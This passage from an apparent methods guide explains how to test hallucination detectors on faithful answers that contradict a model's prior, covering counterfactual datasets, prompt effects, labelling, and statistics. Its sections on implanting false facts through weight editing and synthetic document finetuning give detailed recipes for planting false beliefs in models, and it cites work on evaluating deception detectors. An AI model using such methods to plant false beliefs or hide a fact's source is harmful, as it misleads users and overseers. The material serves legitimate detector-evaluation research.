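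These scores are out of date, but current models still resist the counterfactual passages. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave FaithEval questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept only questions that all five models repeatedly answered correctly without a passage. FaithEval was the only dataset in their comparison on which the models did not usually follow the passage. The models usually followed passages from an older dataset, ConflictQA, and passages that Luo and colleagues generated from advanced questions in health, economics and psychology.

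We can't compare this directly with the 2024 scores, because Luo and colleagues asked for a short justification followed by a letter. Their explanation is that blatant falsehoods are easy to resist. This fits how Ming and colleagues chose the false answers, because they picked wrong options at random and such options are often absurd. FaithEval is therefore a poor choice for getting current models to generate faithful answers. A tester could still pair its passages with prewritten answers to see how a detector treats very implausible facts. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a recent model, uses only FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent tasks.

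### What makes a model follow the passage

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of fact. Jeripity Venkata found, using 450 questions, that models resist contradictions more when the subject is popular, and also varied how the contradiction was presented to the model. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model followed a single sentence that named a wrong answer. The last two rows come from a subset of 100 questions.

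| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence, then the question | 98 | 99 | 98 | 85 | 96 |
| The model answers first and sees the sentence in a later turn | 84 | 85 | 96 | 73 | 53 |
| "Based only on the document" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "Use your own knowledge, not the document" | 6 | 8 | 12 | 51 | 71 |

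The instruction about which source to use had the largest effect by far. A subject's popularity mattered mainly when the model had already given its own answer. In that case, Claude followed the sentence for 95% of the least-viewed third of subjects and 72% of the most-viewed third, and GPT-5.5's figures were almost the same. When the sentence just came before the question, both models followed it at least 97% of the time at every level of popularity. GPT-5.5 also followed the sentence 98% of the time when a single prompt included what it had "said", instead of an earlier turn.

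How often a fact changes may also affect whether a model adopts the passage's answer. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each on three kinds of fact. Static facts had no recorded edits in Wikidata, temporal facts had more than one, and disputable facts came from edits that Wikipedia users had made and reversed on controversial articles. Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer in 78% of static cases, 61% of temporal ones and 64% of disputable ones. For Qwen2, the figures were 61%, 45% and 60%. Llama-2 kept its original answer in only 6% of static cases and 9% of temporal ones, so much of the difference between its static and temporal switching rates probably came from answers that matched neither its original answer nor the passage's.

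Marjanović and colleagues also measured how far a passage shifted Llama-2's answers to questions about temporal facts. The shift had correlations of −0.27 with the number of edits, 0.10 with the subject's popularity and 0.003 with semantic entropy before the model read the passage. Even the number of edits accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Jeripity Venkata found the opposite, that popularity predicted resistance and edits did not. But that study counted edits to everything recorded about a subject, while Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact. The models Marjanović and colleagues tested also answered few questions correctly without a passage (13% of the static questions for Llama-2), so in many cases the passage filled a gap rather than overturning a belief.

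The form of the question can also affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on false statements, such as a wrong capital city. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of ..." changed the model's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. Larger models generally relied more on memory. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the passage's answer, raising its probability by a median of 19 percentage points.

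All this suggests that a tester can generate faithful answers by giving the model a fluent passage, a plain question and an instruction to answer only from the passage. Telling the same model to use its own knowledge is one way to collect memory answers, but then the two sets of answers come from different instructions. This won't affect a judge that is given only the passage and the answer. But an uncertainty signal or a probe could pick up the change of instruction, and the tester might mistake that for a response to the answer.

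### Models that silently correct the source

A model that follows the passage when answering a direct question may still depart from it when writing longer texts. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call harmful factuality hallucination, in which a model replaces a false statement in its source with the true one. For example, if a student's essay calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period, a model asked to summarise it might call him Chinese. The summary would be true of the world but misrepresent the essay.

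Li and colleagues altered names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise the texts, rephrase them or answer questions about them. One method added random noise to the numbers that represent an entity inside a small language model, then chose the word whose representation was closest to the result. The other used GPT-4o to supply a false entity of the same type. They then checked whether the output contained the false entity, the original, both or neither.

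With the noise method, GPT-4o restored the original entity in 5.4% of cases when summarising, compared with 2.8% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. These rates look low because most of the altered entities did not appear in the summaries in either form. When the summary mentioned at least one version, GPT-4o restored the original and dropped the false one in 32% of cases. With the replacements that GPT-4o had supplied, the figure was 10%. The noise method reduces a name of several words to a single word, so some of its changes may have looked like slips.

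GPT-4o also restored entities more often when they came early in the text. Among entities that the summary mentioned, again with the noise method, it restored 41% of those from the first quarter of the text and 21% of those from the last quarter. An injected fact in the opening sentence of a biography may therefore be especially likely to disappear from a summary.

Instructing the model to "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text" and not to use its internal knowledge cut the rate of silent corrections roughly in half. GPT-4.1's rate fell from more than 5% of all altered entities to less than 2.5%. The models in this study are no longer current, but testers should not assume that an instruction removes the problem. They should include one and still check every output, because a silently corrected summary gives no sign that anything has changed.

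### A labelling scheme

Generated outputs fall into five groups. The table shows how a detector should treat each group, depending on whether it is checking that the passage supports the answer or that the answer is true.

| Label | Example | Support check | Truth check | Place in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "Her mother tongue was English." | Pass | Flag | Main test |
| Memory | "Her mother tongue was French." | Flag | Pass | Main test |
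| Hedged | "The passage says English, though in fact it was French." | No single label | Pass | Separate group |
| Refusal | "I can't answer that." | None | None | Count only |
| Neither | "Her mother tongue was German." | Flag | Flag | Sanity check |

The tester needs faithful answers to measure the conflict penalty. A detector that passes everything would have no conflict penalty, so the tester also needs memory answers to check whether a detector that passes "English" has compared the answer with the passage. A refusal makes no claim about Darrieux, so the detector can't be scored on it, but the tester should still count refusals because their frequency varies by model and topic. When Luo and colleagues asked models to work false documents into realistic tasks, such as a hospital protocol, Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. Blank and garbled outputs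 belong with the refusals, and "neither" is best kept for answers that name a third thing.

Hedges are harder to label because they contain two claims. In "The passage gives English as her mother tongue, but it was really French", the first claim is true and supported by the passage, while the second is true but contradicts the passage. A support checker that flags the whole sentence is right about the second claim and wrong about the first. If the detector can score claims separately, the tester should split the hedge and label each part. If it gives only one score, the hedge has no correct label under a support check, so the tester should leave it out of the conflict penalty and report how often such hedges occurred.

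Some hedged answers still follow the passage, as in "This contradicts what I know, but going by the passage, it was English". Luo and colleagues distinguish this flagged adoption from silent adoption, in which the model follows the passage without comment. Both commit to the faithful answer, but the tester should record flagged adoptions separately, because the warning alerts a judge to a problem and could by itself raise the flagging rate.

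Separating hedges from silent errors can greatly change a result. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) counts wrong answers given without a warning as a separate category. On questions with a false retrieved fact, its method reduced such answers from 69.2% to 11.1% in a Qwen model. *RFEval* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reasoning, treating a correction as faithful if the model announces it and unfaithful if it does not.

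Adding "according to the passage" to an answer also affects its label. "Her mother tongue was English" is false, but "According to the passage, her mother tongue was English" is true because it is a claim about the passage, so a truth checker should pass it. The tester should use the same form for altered and unaltered passages.

Sorting the outputs automatically can mislabel them. A search for the word "English" would label "not English but French" as faithful. The follow-up study *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) added a rule for negation to prevent this. A language model can sort the outputs more flexibly, but if the tester asks it whether each answer is correct, it may reject faithful answers because of its own prior. The labels would then contain the bias that the test is supposed to measure. It's safer to ask the model which language the answer names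 and whether the answer expresses doubt, and to have a person read a sample.

### Answers that go missing

Dropping everything except faithful answers makes the remaining sample unrepresentative. In the follow-up study, 22% to 51% of responses about obscure subjects, depending on the model, either matched neither the false answer nor the correct one or hedged between them. The main analysis excluded these responses, which left 3,805 of 4,799. The earlier study checked the effect of such exclusions by repeating the analysis with all such responses counted as following the document, and again with all of them counted as resisting it. The effect of popularity held in four of the five models, but not in Gemini.

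This loss of answers can hide part of the conflict penalty in a detector test. Suppose 50 questions have weak priors and 50 have strong ones, and the detector's penalty is 10 percentage points on the weak-prior questions and 40 on the strong-prior ones, for an average of 25. If the model gives faithful answers to 45 of the weak-prior questions and only 15 of the strong-prior ones, the average over the remaining answers is 17.5. The detector looks better than it is because most of the strong-prior questions were excluded.

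Discarding hedged answers can cause the same distortion. Luo and colleagues found that as their false documents became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. A tester who discards hedges therefore mostly discards the least plausible facts, which would bias a comparison between random and plausible swaps.

Weighting the results so that strong and weak priors count equally would restore the average of 25 in the example. In practice it probably corrects only part of the bias, because even among questions with strong priors, the model likely kept its own answer on the facts it knew best. When a question drops out, the tester should also drop the matching unaltered passage, or the control group will contain famous subjects that the altered group lacks.

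For detectors that only read text, the tester can use prewritten answers to check directly whether the penalty measured on generated answers was too low. The tester writes faithful answers to all the questions, then compares the questions on which the model fell back on memory with the rest. If the detector flags the prewritten answers more often in the first group, relative to their controls, the measured penalty was too low.

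Detectors that depend on the model's own sampled answers don't allow this check. The best option is to tell the model to use only the passage, so that as few answers as possible are lost. In the follow-up study, eight models followed the document 95% to 99% of the time under such an instruction. But telling the model to set its own knowledge aside may also reduce the uncertainty that the tester wants to measure. A tester who has the resources should run the test both with and without the instruction, and report how many faithful answers each version produced.

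## Implanting the fact by training

A model can repeat an injected fact from an altered passage without believing it. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) placed false facts in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

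Training the fact into the model removes the need for a passage in the prompt. The model then generates the claim that Darrieux's mother tongue was English in the same way as anything else it has learned. This is closer to the case that motivates these tests, in which a model has learned a surprising truth from recent papers although most of its training data repeats the old view. Uncertainty signals and truth probes depend on the model's own state, so they may react to what remains of the old view, and tests that put the fact in the prompt can't show whether they do. The method adds less for LLM judges because they can grade prewritten answers.

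However, if the training works completely, "English" becomes the model's new prior, leaving no conflict for these signals to detect. A low conflict penalty could therefore mean either that the detector handles conflict well or that no conflict remains, so the tester needs to know how thoroughly the model has learned the fact.

### Editing the weights directly

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for their editing method, ROME, which became a starting point for later editing methods. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL stores a fact. They gave the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Then they ran the prompt again with random noise added to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal state to its normal value. If restoring a state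 brings "Seattle" back, that state probably carries the fact. Across 1,000 facts, restoring states had a strong effect in the middle layers at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the subject's name. Most of this effect came from the layers' feed-forward parts, which process each token separately.

ROME treats a weight matrix *W* in one of these layers as a lookup table that returns a value vector for each key vector. For the Darrieux fact, the edit would take three steps:

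1. Find the key *k* for the subject by averaging the layer's activations at the last token of "Danielle Darrieux" over 50 short random openings.
2. Search for a value *v* that would make the model complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that she remains an actress.
3. Change the matrix so that it returns *v* for *k*:

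W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C*, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that usually occur. Including it minimizes the disturbance to other stored facts.

After ROME edits on 7,500 CounterFact records, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the original on 96% of the paraphrased prompts. Ordinary finetuning of one layer on the same statement reached 88%, but it did more damage to other facts. The finetuned model kept the right answer on 40% of the neighbouring prompts, compared with 75% for ROME.

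ROME has two limits that matter for a detector test. An edit works in only one direction, so a model taught that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark needs a second edit to name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's landmark. Edited models also make up details that the edit doesn't settle, as GPT-J did when it described Darrieux as an American lawyer. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

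*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduces a later method, which also uses the activation at the subject's last token as a key and links it to the new object. Slocum and colleagues chose this method as the state of the art when they compared ways to implant facts. They wanted to implant whole stories, so they split each story into single sentences and edited each one into the model.

Implanting facts by training proved awkward. The activation at the last token of the subject reflects everything earlier in the sentence, so a long sentence links the new object to its wording as well as to its subject. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" avoids that but doesn't identify the amendment. Rewording each claim in many ways did not consistently help.

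### Synthetic document finetuning

SDF teaches the fact through ordinary-looking text. Slocum and colleagues built on a procedure that Wang and others published in April 2025, and it works as follows:

1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs that describe a world in which the fact is true, with its background and consequences. The context settles questions that the bare fact leaves open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, would the Earth's year have a different length?
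2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then think of specific documents of each type.
3. Have it write the documents, at about 500 tokens each.
4. Have a model criticise and revise each document once. A second round of revision made no difference or did slight harm.
5. Put the same short marker in front of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
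6. Finetune a chat model to predict the text of 40,000 documents and 40,000 web pages, leaving the marker itself out of the training objective.

Writing the documents for one fact cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5 and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. If a company doesn't let customers train its models on plain documents, researchers can use synthetic conversations instead. Slocum and colleagues did this to implant facts in the GPT-4.1 models, with strong results.

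They also tested which features of the documents matter, and found that the largest gains came from stating the fact plainly and keeping every document consistent with the universe context. Realism mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, although Schuster and colleagues found that a named source makes a claim in the prompt more persuasive. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in other contexts. The model typically began to give the false answers at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

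Sutradhar and Roger varied their documents by combining 18 document types with six styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the altered fact, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. A final edit removed hedges and every allusion to the true fact. This probably makes the altered fact easier to implant, but it also makes the documents less like the literature on a real discovery, which usually discusses the view that the discovery overturned. A tester who wants a closer resemblance could keep some of the allusions and check whether training still implants the fact.

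### How deeply the model absorbs the fact

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" for the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and sorted them into four classes by plausibility:

| Class | Example | Value for a detector test |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Control only, because the model has no memory to contradict |
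| Before it ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts a specific memory |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Strongest conflict, but hardest to implant |

For each fact, they compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with prompting. To give prompting a fair chance, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible and used the one that worked best.

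The researchers tested whether the implanted fact generalized by using tasks that never stated it. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery's kitchen, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response matched a description of the false version of the world or the true one, so it did not have to decide whether the response was true. The researchers left out unclear responses.

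Prompting and SDF both did well on these tasks except with egregious facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly. A tester who measured only generality might therefore conclude that a good prompt works as well as training.

Slocum and colleagues tested how robust the implanted facts were by telling the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while SDF models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade Claude with details from the universe context. Slocum and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on six of the facts, and it kept to its answers about equally well however long it reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens.

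SDF was much less reliable with egregious facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Such a model is the worst case for a detector test, because the tester can't tell which belief it holds when it answers a given question.

A tester can partly predict these failures. Before any training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained around 60% of the variation between facts in most of their measures of success. It is similar to the gap in log probability that a tester would already have computed to measure the prior. The facts that resist implanting are largely those with the strongest priors, so a test set built by training loses many of the hardest conflicts, as one built by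 prompting does.

Across open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in six implanted facts stayed level or rose with model size. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### One model that accepts any fact

SDF needs a separate document collection for every fact and usually a separate training run. At $80 per collection, documents for 200 facts would cost $16,000 before any training. Testers can save on training by implanting several facts at once. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into one 8-billion-parameter model. But each extra fact makes it harder to tell which fact caused a side effect.

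Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that accepts whatever fact the tester writes inside a special tag in the system prompt. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF. Each training example is a tagged fact followed by a document that treats it as true, and the model learns to predict only the document. Their main model, based on Qwen3-8B, was trained on about half a million examples covering 1,025 facts. Some of the facts were true, so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with falsehood. Other examples had an empty tag, an irrelevant fact or no tag, and taught the model to answer normally in those cases.

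They then tested the model on facts it had not been trained on. A response counted towards the belief rate only if it acted on the fact and mentioned neither the tag nor the prompt, including in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably raised the rates after training. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after training on 100 facts to about 0.6 after training on 4,000.

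The model abandoned the implanted fact more easily than SDF models did when a user disagreed with it. In the push-back test, the user asked about the fact, asked whether the model was sure, and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model passed only if it asserted the fact in both its first and last answers. It did better than the original model with the fact in its prompt, but worse than models trained on each fact separately. It also did worse on questions that presupposed the true version, such as one about ferry routes past New York's skyline when the tag had placed the city in the Himalayas.

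Sutradhar and Roger added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. This improved the model's results under push-back, though not to the level of SDF. They warn that the reward was almost the same as their main measure, so the model may have learned only not to mention the tag. The method also looks weaker in a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt, so it was mostly just following the tag.

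This method lets the tester put the false fact in the tag for one run and the true one for the next, then compare the detector's scores on the same weights. But the fact is still in the prompt, so a signal that depends on the model's probabilities or activations may respond to the tag, which is the problem that training was supposed to remove.

Both kinds of SDF also lead the model to make claims that the tester never planned. Given the invented fact that Tom Hanks had retired to run a pottery business in Maine, the model named the business "Hanks Pottery" and placed it in the town of Waldoboro. A detector that flags the town may be reacting to an unsupported detail rather than to the conflict with what the model believes. Short answers to direct questions reduce this risk. A detailed universe context also helps because the tester can check the model's claims against it.

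### When the fact spreads

Training on a surprising text can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts ranging from plain facts to scrambled words. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". They trained a model on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other training data, then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme.

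One text claimed, among other fantasies about hurricanes, that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water by saying that it is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". It also gave vermilion as a colour of sand and of human skin. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues call this priming and measure it as a ratio:

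priming = average over unrelated prompts of [ P(keyword) after training / P(keyword) before training ]

If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 on every prompt, the score is 100.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the text before training. Priming tended to occur when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was little above that. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and in PaLM 2 it appeared after training on a text as few as three times. The pattern was much weaker when the text was only in the prompt.

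This is a problem for testers because injected facts are improbable by design. A model that has learned that Darrieux's mother tongue was English may start to give English as the mother tongue of other French actors. Those answers are often the test's controls. If some of them have become false, a good detector will flag them, the flagging rate on the controls will rise, and the conflict penalty will look smaller than it is. To check for this, the tester can use CounterFact's neighbouring prompts to ask the trained model about similar people, then drop any control whose answer has changed.

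Sun, Aksitov and colleagues also found two ways to limit the spread while still letting the model learn the text. One is to rewrite the text so that intermediate ideas lead up to the surprising word and make it less improbable. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. The other is to discard the largest 8% of the changes to the model's parameters, which reduced priming by a median of 96% in PaLM 2. The varied documents of SDF may already have some of the same effect as the rewriting, but the Outlandish experiments repeated single texts in fairly small models, so their figures don't apply directly to SDF.

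SDF can also make a model bring up the implanted fact where it isn't relevant. In one of Slocum and colleagues' tests, a model had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model brought up Relyvrio. The marker and the added web pages, which are meant to prevent this, substantially reduced such mentions but did not eliminate them.

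Trained models also often revealed the implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, because the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. A model that has learned to present a fact as astonishing may give answers that make a judge suspicious, so the tester should tell the model that writes the documents to treat the fact as unremarkable.

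### Changes to the model as a whole

Some side effects extend beyond the implanted topic. Sutradhar and Roger checked whether their models could still tell real things from invented ones. They gave each model the prompt "Is [name] real or fictional? It is" and measured the probability of "real" as the next word. Their score is the average probability for 24 real names minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The fictional names included well-known ones such as Hogwarts and newly made-up ones such as "orrenite".

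The prompt-conditioned model kept most of the original model's separation, while the models trained by SDF on a single fact lost it. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed in either case, so a tester who checked only those scores would have missed the damage. The loss undermines the control with fictional entities, because a model that treats any name as real may answer questions about fictional entities too confidently.

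SDF also leaves traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models before and after training on narrow topics. Twenty of the models had learned false facts through SDF. For each model, the researchers computed the average change in activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. When they translated this change into words, the words were often related to the training topic. When they added the change to the trained model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled its training documents.

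An AI agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general topic for 91% of the models. The best agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. So a model trained on false baking advice carries traces of baking even while it processes a text about something else. A probe or another detector that uses activations might react to these traces, and the tester could mistake the reaction for a conflict penalty.

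Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting, because every training document shares one theme and the model does better in training by always representing it. Adding just one unrelated web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents mostly failed to identify the topic. But the added text also weakened the implanted fact, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B.

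The best control for a detector test is probably a second copy of the model, trained in exactly the same way on documents that say Darrieux's mother tongue was French. Both copies have then been narrowly finetuned on synthetic text about the same woman, so they differ mainly in whether the fact contradicts what the model knew. This doubles the amount of training, but a change in an activation-based score is hard to interpret if the trained model is compared only with the original.

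### Whether the model believes the fact

All of this assumes that the tester knows what the trained model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question that assumption in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They study detectors of deliberate deception, which need test cases where a model says something it believes is false. They had hoped to create such cases by training a belief into a model and then treating that belief as known. They concluded that a tester would still have to find out what the model believes, because the only way to check whether the training worked is to use the same methods as for any other belief.

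A model may also play along with a fact without believing it, and its beliefs can change with the context. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini, told in its system prompt that it was the rival model Qwen, was hard to persuade otherwise. But in more contrived scenarios, telling it "You can stop roleplaying now" and then asking it to describe itself almost always made it call itself Gemini again. They expect implanted facts to vary in the same way, depending more on a fact's content than on how the model acquired it.

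The measures of belief depth answer part of this objection, and Smith and colleagues themselves recommend Slocum and colleagues' study as an example of how to check. To test for role-play, Slocum and colleagues told a model without SDF training to pretend that a false fact was true. It answered open questions much as an SDF model would, but when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, it mostly stopped pretending. SDF models given similar instructions kept affirming the false fact, so they were probably not just pretending.

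The objection still holds for individual facts. Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something we attribute to a system because doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On that view, the model that applies the inverse cube law in one setting and rejects it in another has no settled belief about gravity, and no further test will uncover one. Behavioural tests also lose their value once a model is trained to pass them, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge about their own reinforcement learning.

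A detector test can work with less than full belief if the tester checks each fact separately. The trained model should assert the fact in the test's format, keep asserting it when told to think critically or to stop role-playing, and apply it in at least one task that doesn't mention it. The tester should choose these checks before training, keep their questions out of the training documents, and report failures by plausibility class. A conflict penalty measured mostly on subtle facts is weak evidence about claims that the model would have rejected outright.

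## Measuring how much a detector penalises faithful answers

Once the answers have labels, the tester runs the detector on four combinations of passage and answer. The passage is either the original or the altered one, and the answer either matches it or doesn't. For example, "French" matches the original biography of Danielle Darrieux, and "English" matches the altered one. Lee and colleagues tested their judges with the same four combinations, using a reference answer in place of a passage.

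The tester needs all four cells because a bad detector can do well on some of them. For example, a detector that ignores the passage and flags whatever contradicts its prior is right in both cells that use original passages.

Studies of logical reasoning use a similar design. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition in which models judge whether short arguments are valid. The organisers sort the arguments by validity and plausibility, and measure how much a model's accuracy depends on content instead of logic. A valid argument with an implausible conclusion corresponds to the answer "English" after the altered biography.

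### An invented example

The conflict penalty compares the two cells with matching answers:

conflict penalty = flag rate on matching answers (altered passages) − flag rate on matching answers (original passages)

Suppose a tester has 200 facts and writes all the answers in advance, so that each cell contains 200 answers. The detector flags this many:

| | Original passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|
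| Matching answer (should pass) | 10 (5%) | 60 (30%) |
| Mismatching answer (should flag) | 190 (95%) | 130 (65%) |

The conflict penalty is 30% − 5%, or 25 percentage points. The detector also misses more errors. It passes 70 memory answers after the altered passages, compared with 10 mismatching answers after the original ones. Its accuracy falls from 95% (380 correct verdicts out of 400) to 67.5% (270 out of 400).

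The 27.5-point fall in accuracy is the average of the 25-point rise in false alarms and the 30-point rise in misses. Two detectors can therefore lose accuracy for opposite reasons. On science questions with plausible swaps, Lee and colleagues' GPT-4o judge lost accuracy mostly by rejecting matching answers, and their Qwen-2.5-72B judge mostly by accepting mismatching ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a detector penalises faithful answers or accepts answers from memory.

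The table also shows how much the detector uses the passage. It flags the injected answers 190 times when the passage contradicts them and 60 times when the passage supports them. A detector that ignored the passage would flag them equally often, so this one responds strongly to the passage, though its prior still affects the result.

A set about fictional entities shows how much of this penalty is due to unfamiliarity. If the detector flags 12% of the matching answers in that set, unfamiliarity accounts for 7 of the 25 points (12 − 5) and the conflict for the other 18 (30 − 12).

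Unfamiliarity alone can cause many false alarms, as Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found in *HALLMARK*, a test of whether tools can tell real academic references from invented ones. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real references in the main set, which were mostly to papers from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of real references to papers from 2024 and 2025, around or after the end of its training data. The existence of a new paper doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, so this rise isn't a conflict penalty. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no rise, although their training data may have included some of the newer papers.

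### Paired tests

Each fact appears with both passages, so the tester can compare the detector's verdicts fact by fact. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm for 8 of the 200 facts with both passages, for 2 only with the original and for 52 only with the altered one. McNemar's test uses only the 54 facts on which the verdict changed. If altering the passage made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a fair coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 52 to 2 would be less than one in a trillion. A 95% confidence interval for the penalty runs from about 19 to 31 points.

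Valjakka and colleagues, who compared automatic hallucination labels with a person's, produced paired data by removing extra details from answers and having the judge grade them again. This turned 45 false alarms into correct verdicts and 4 correct verdicts into false alarms. Most changes were in one direction, which is much stronger evidence than two separate false-alarm rates would be.

The tester can't pair the fictional entities with the real facts in this way, so the split between unfamiliarity and conflict is less certain than the total. With 200 fictional entities, the interval is about 2 to 12 for the 7 points and about 10 to 26 for the 18 points. A tester who cares about the split needs more fictional entities.

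If the test includes several wordings or several altered passages for each fact, the results for one fact are not independent. A bootstrap can account for this if the tester repeatedly draws facts at random with replacement, keeps all the versions of each fact together, and recalculates the penalty for each draw. *Don't Pick a Winner* uses this method for its intervals. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) similarly redraws whole prompts and recalculates the scores of both groups it compares from each draw.

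### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels can make the penalty look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose 10 of the 200 altered passages don't support the injected fact, and the detector rightly flags the 10 answers that the tester wrongly labelled faithful. Without those 10 facts, it flags 50 of 190 faithful answers, or 26%, and the penalty falls from 25 points to about 21. The original passages probably contain fewer such errors, so comparing the two sets doesn't cancel them out.

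A labeller that shares the detector's prior can hide most of the penalty. Suppose a language model labels the generated answers and wrongly marks 40 of the 200 faithful ones as hallucinations. If the detector flags the same 40, the test counts those flags as correct. The detector then has 20 false alarms among the 160 answers still labelled faithful, so its measured false-alarm rate is 12.5% and the measured penalty is only 7.5 points.

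Automatic labelling methods often make mostly one kind of error. With the stricter of Valjakka and colleagues' prompts, GPT-5.4 raised 381 false alarms and missed only 4 hallucinations. For a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, at least 98% of errors were false alarms. None of the automatic methods agreed with the main human labeller as closely as a second person did.

Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking automatic labels against a small set that people have labelled by the criterion the benchmark is meant to measure. For altered passages, this means asking people whether the passage supports the answer and telling them to ignore whether the answer is true.

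### Thresholds and false alarms

Many detectors return a score instead of a verdict, so the tester must choose a threshold above which an answer is flagged. The penalty depends on this choice. At a very high threshold, the detector flags almost nothing, so the penalty is almost zero however biased the detector is.

The tester should set the threshold on the original passages, for instance so that the detector flags 5% of matching answers, and use the same threshold for the altered ones. A separate threshold for the altered passages could remove the penalty from the results, but users couldn't apply it in practice because they don't know in advance which answers conflict with the detector's prior.

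A threshold set on another dataset may also be unsuitable. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) describes a detector trained on data in which 96% of examples contained hallucinations. It flagged too much when applied to question-answering datasets with few hallucinations. Another detector, trained on summaries with few hallucinations, flagged too little.

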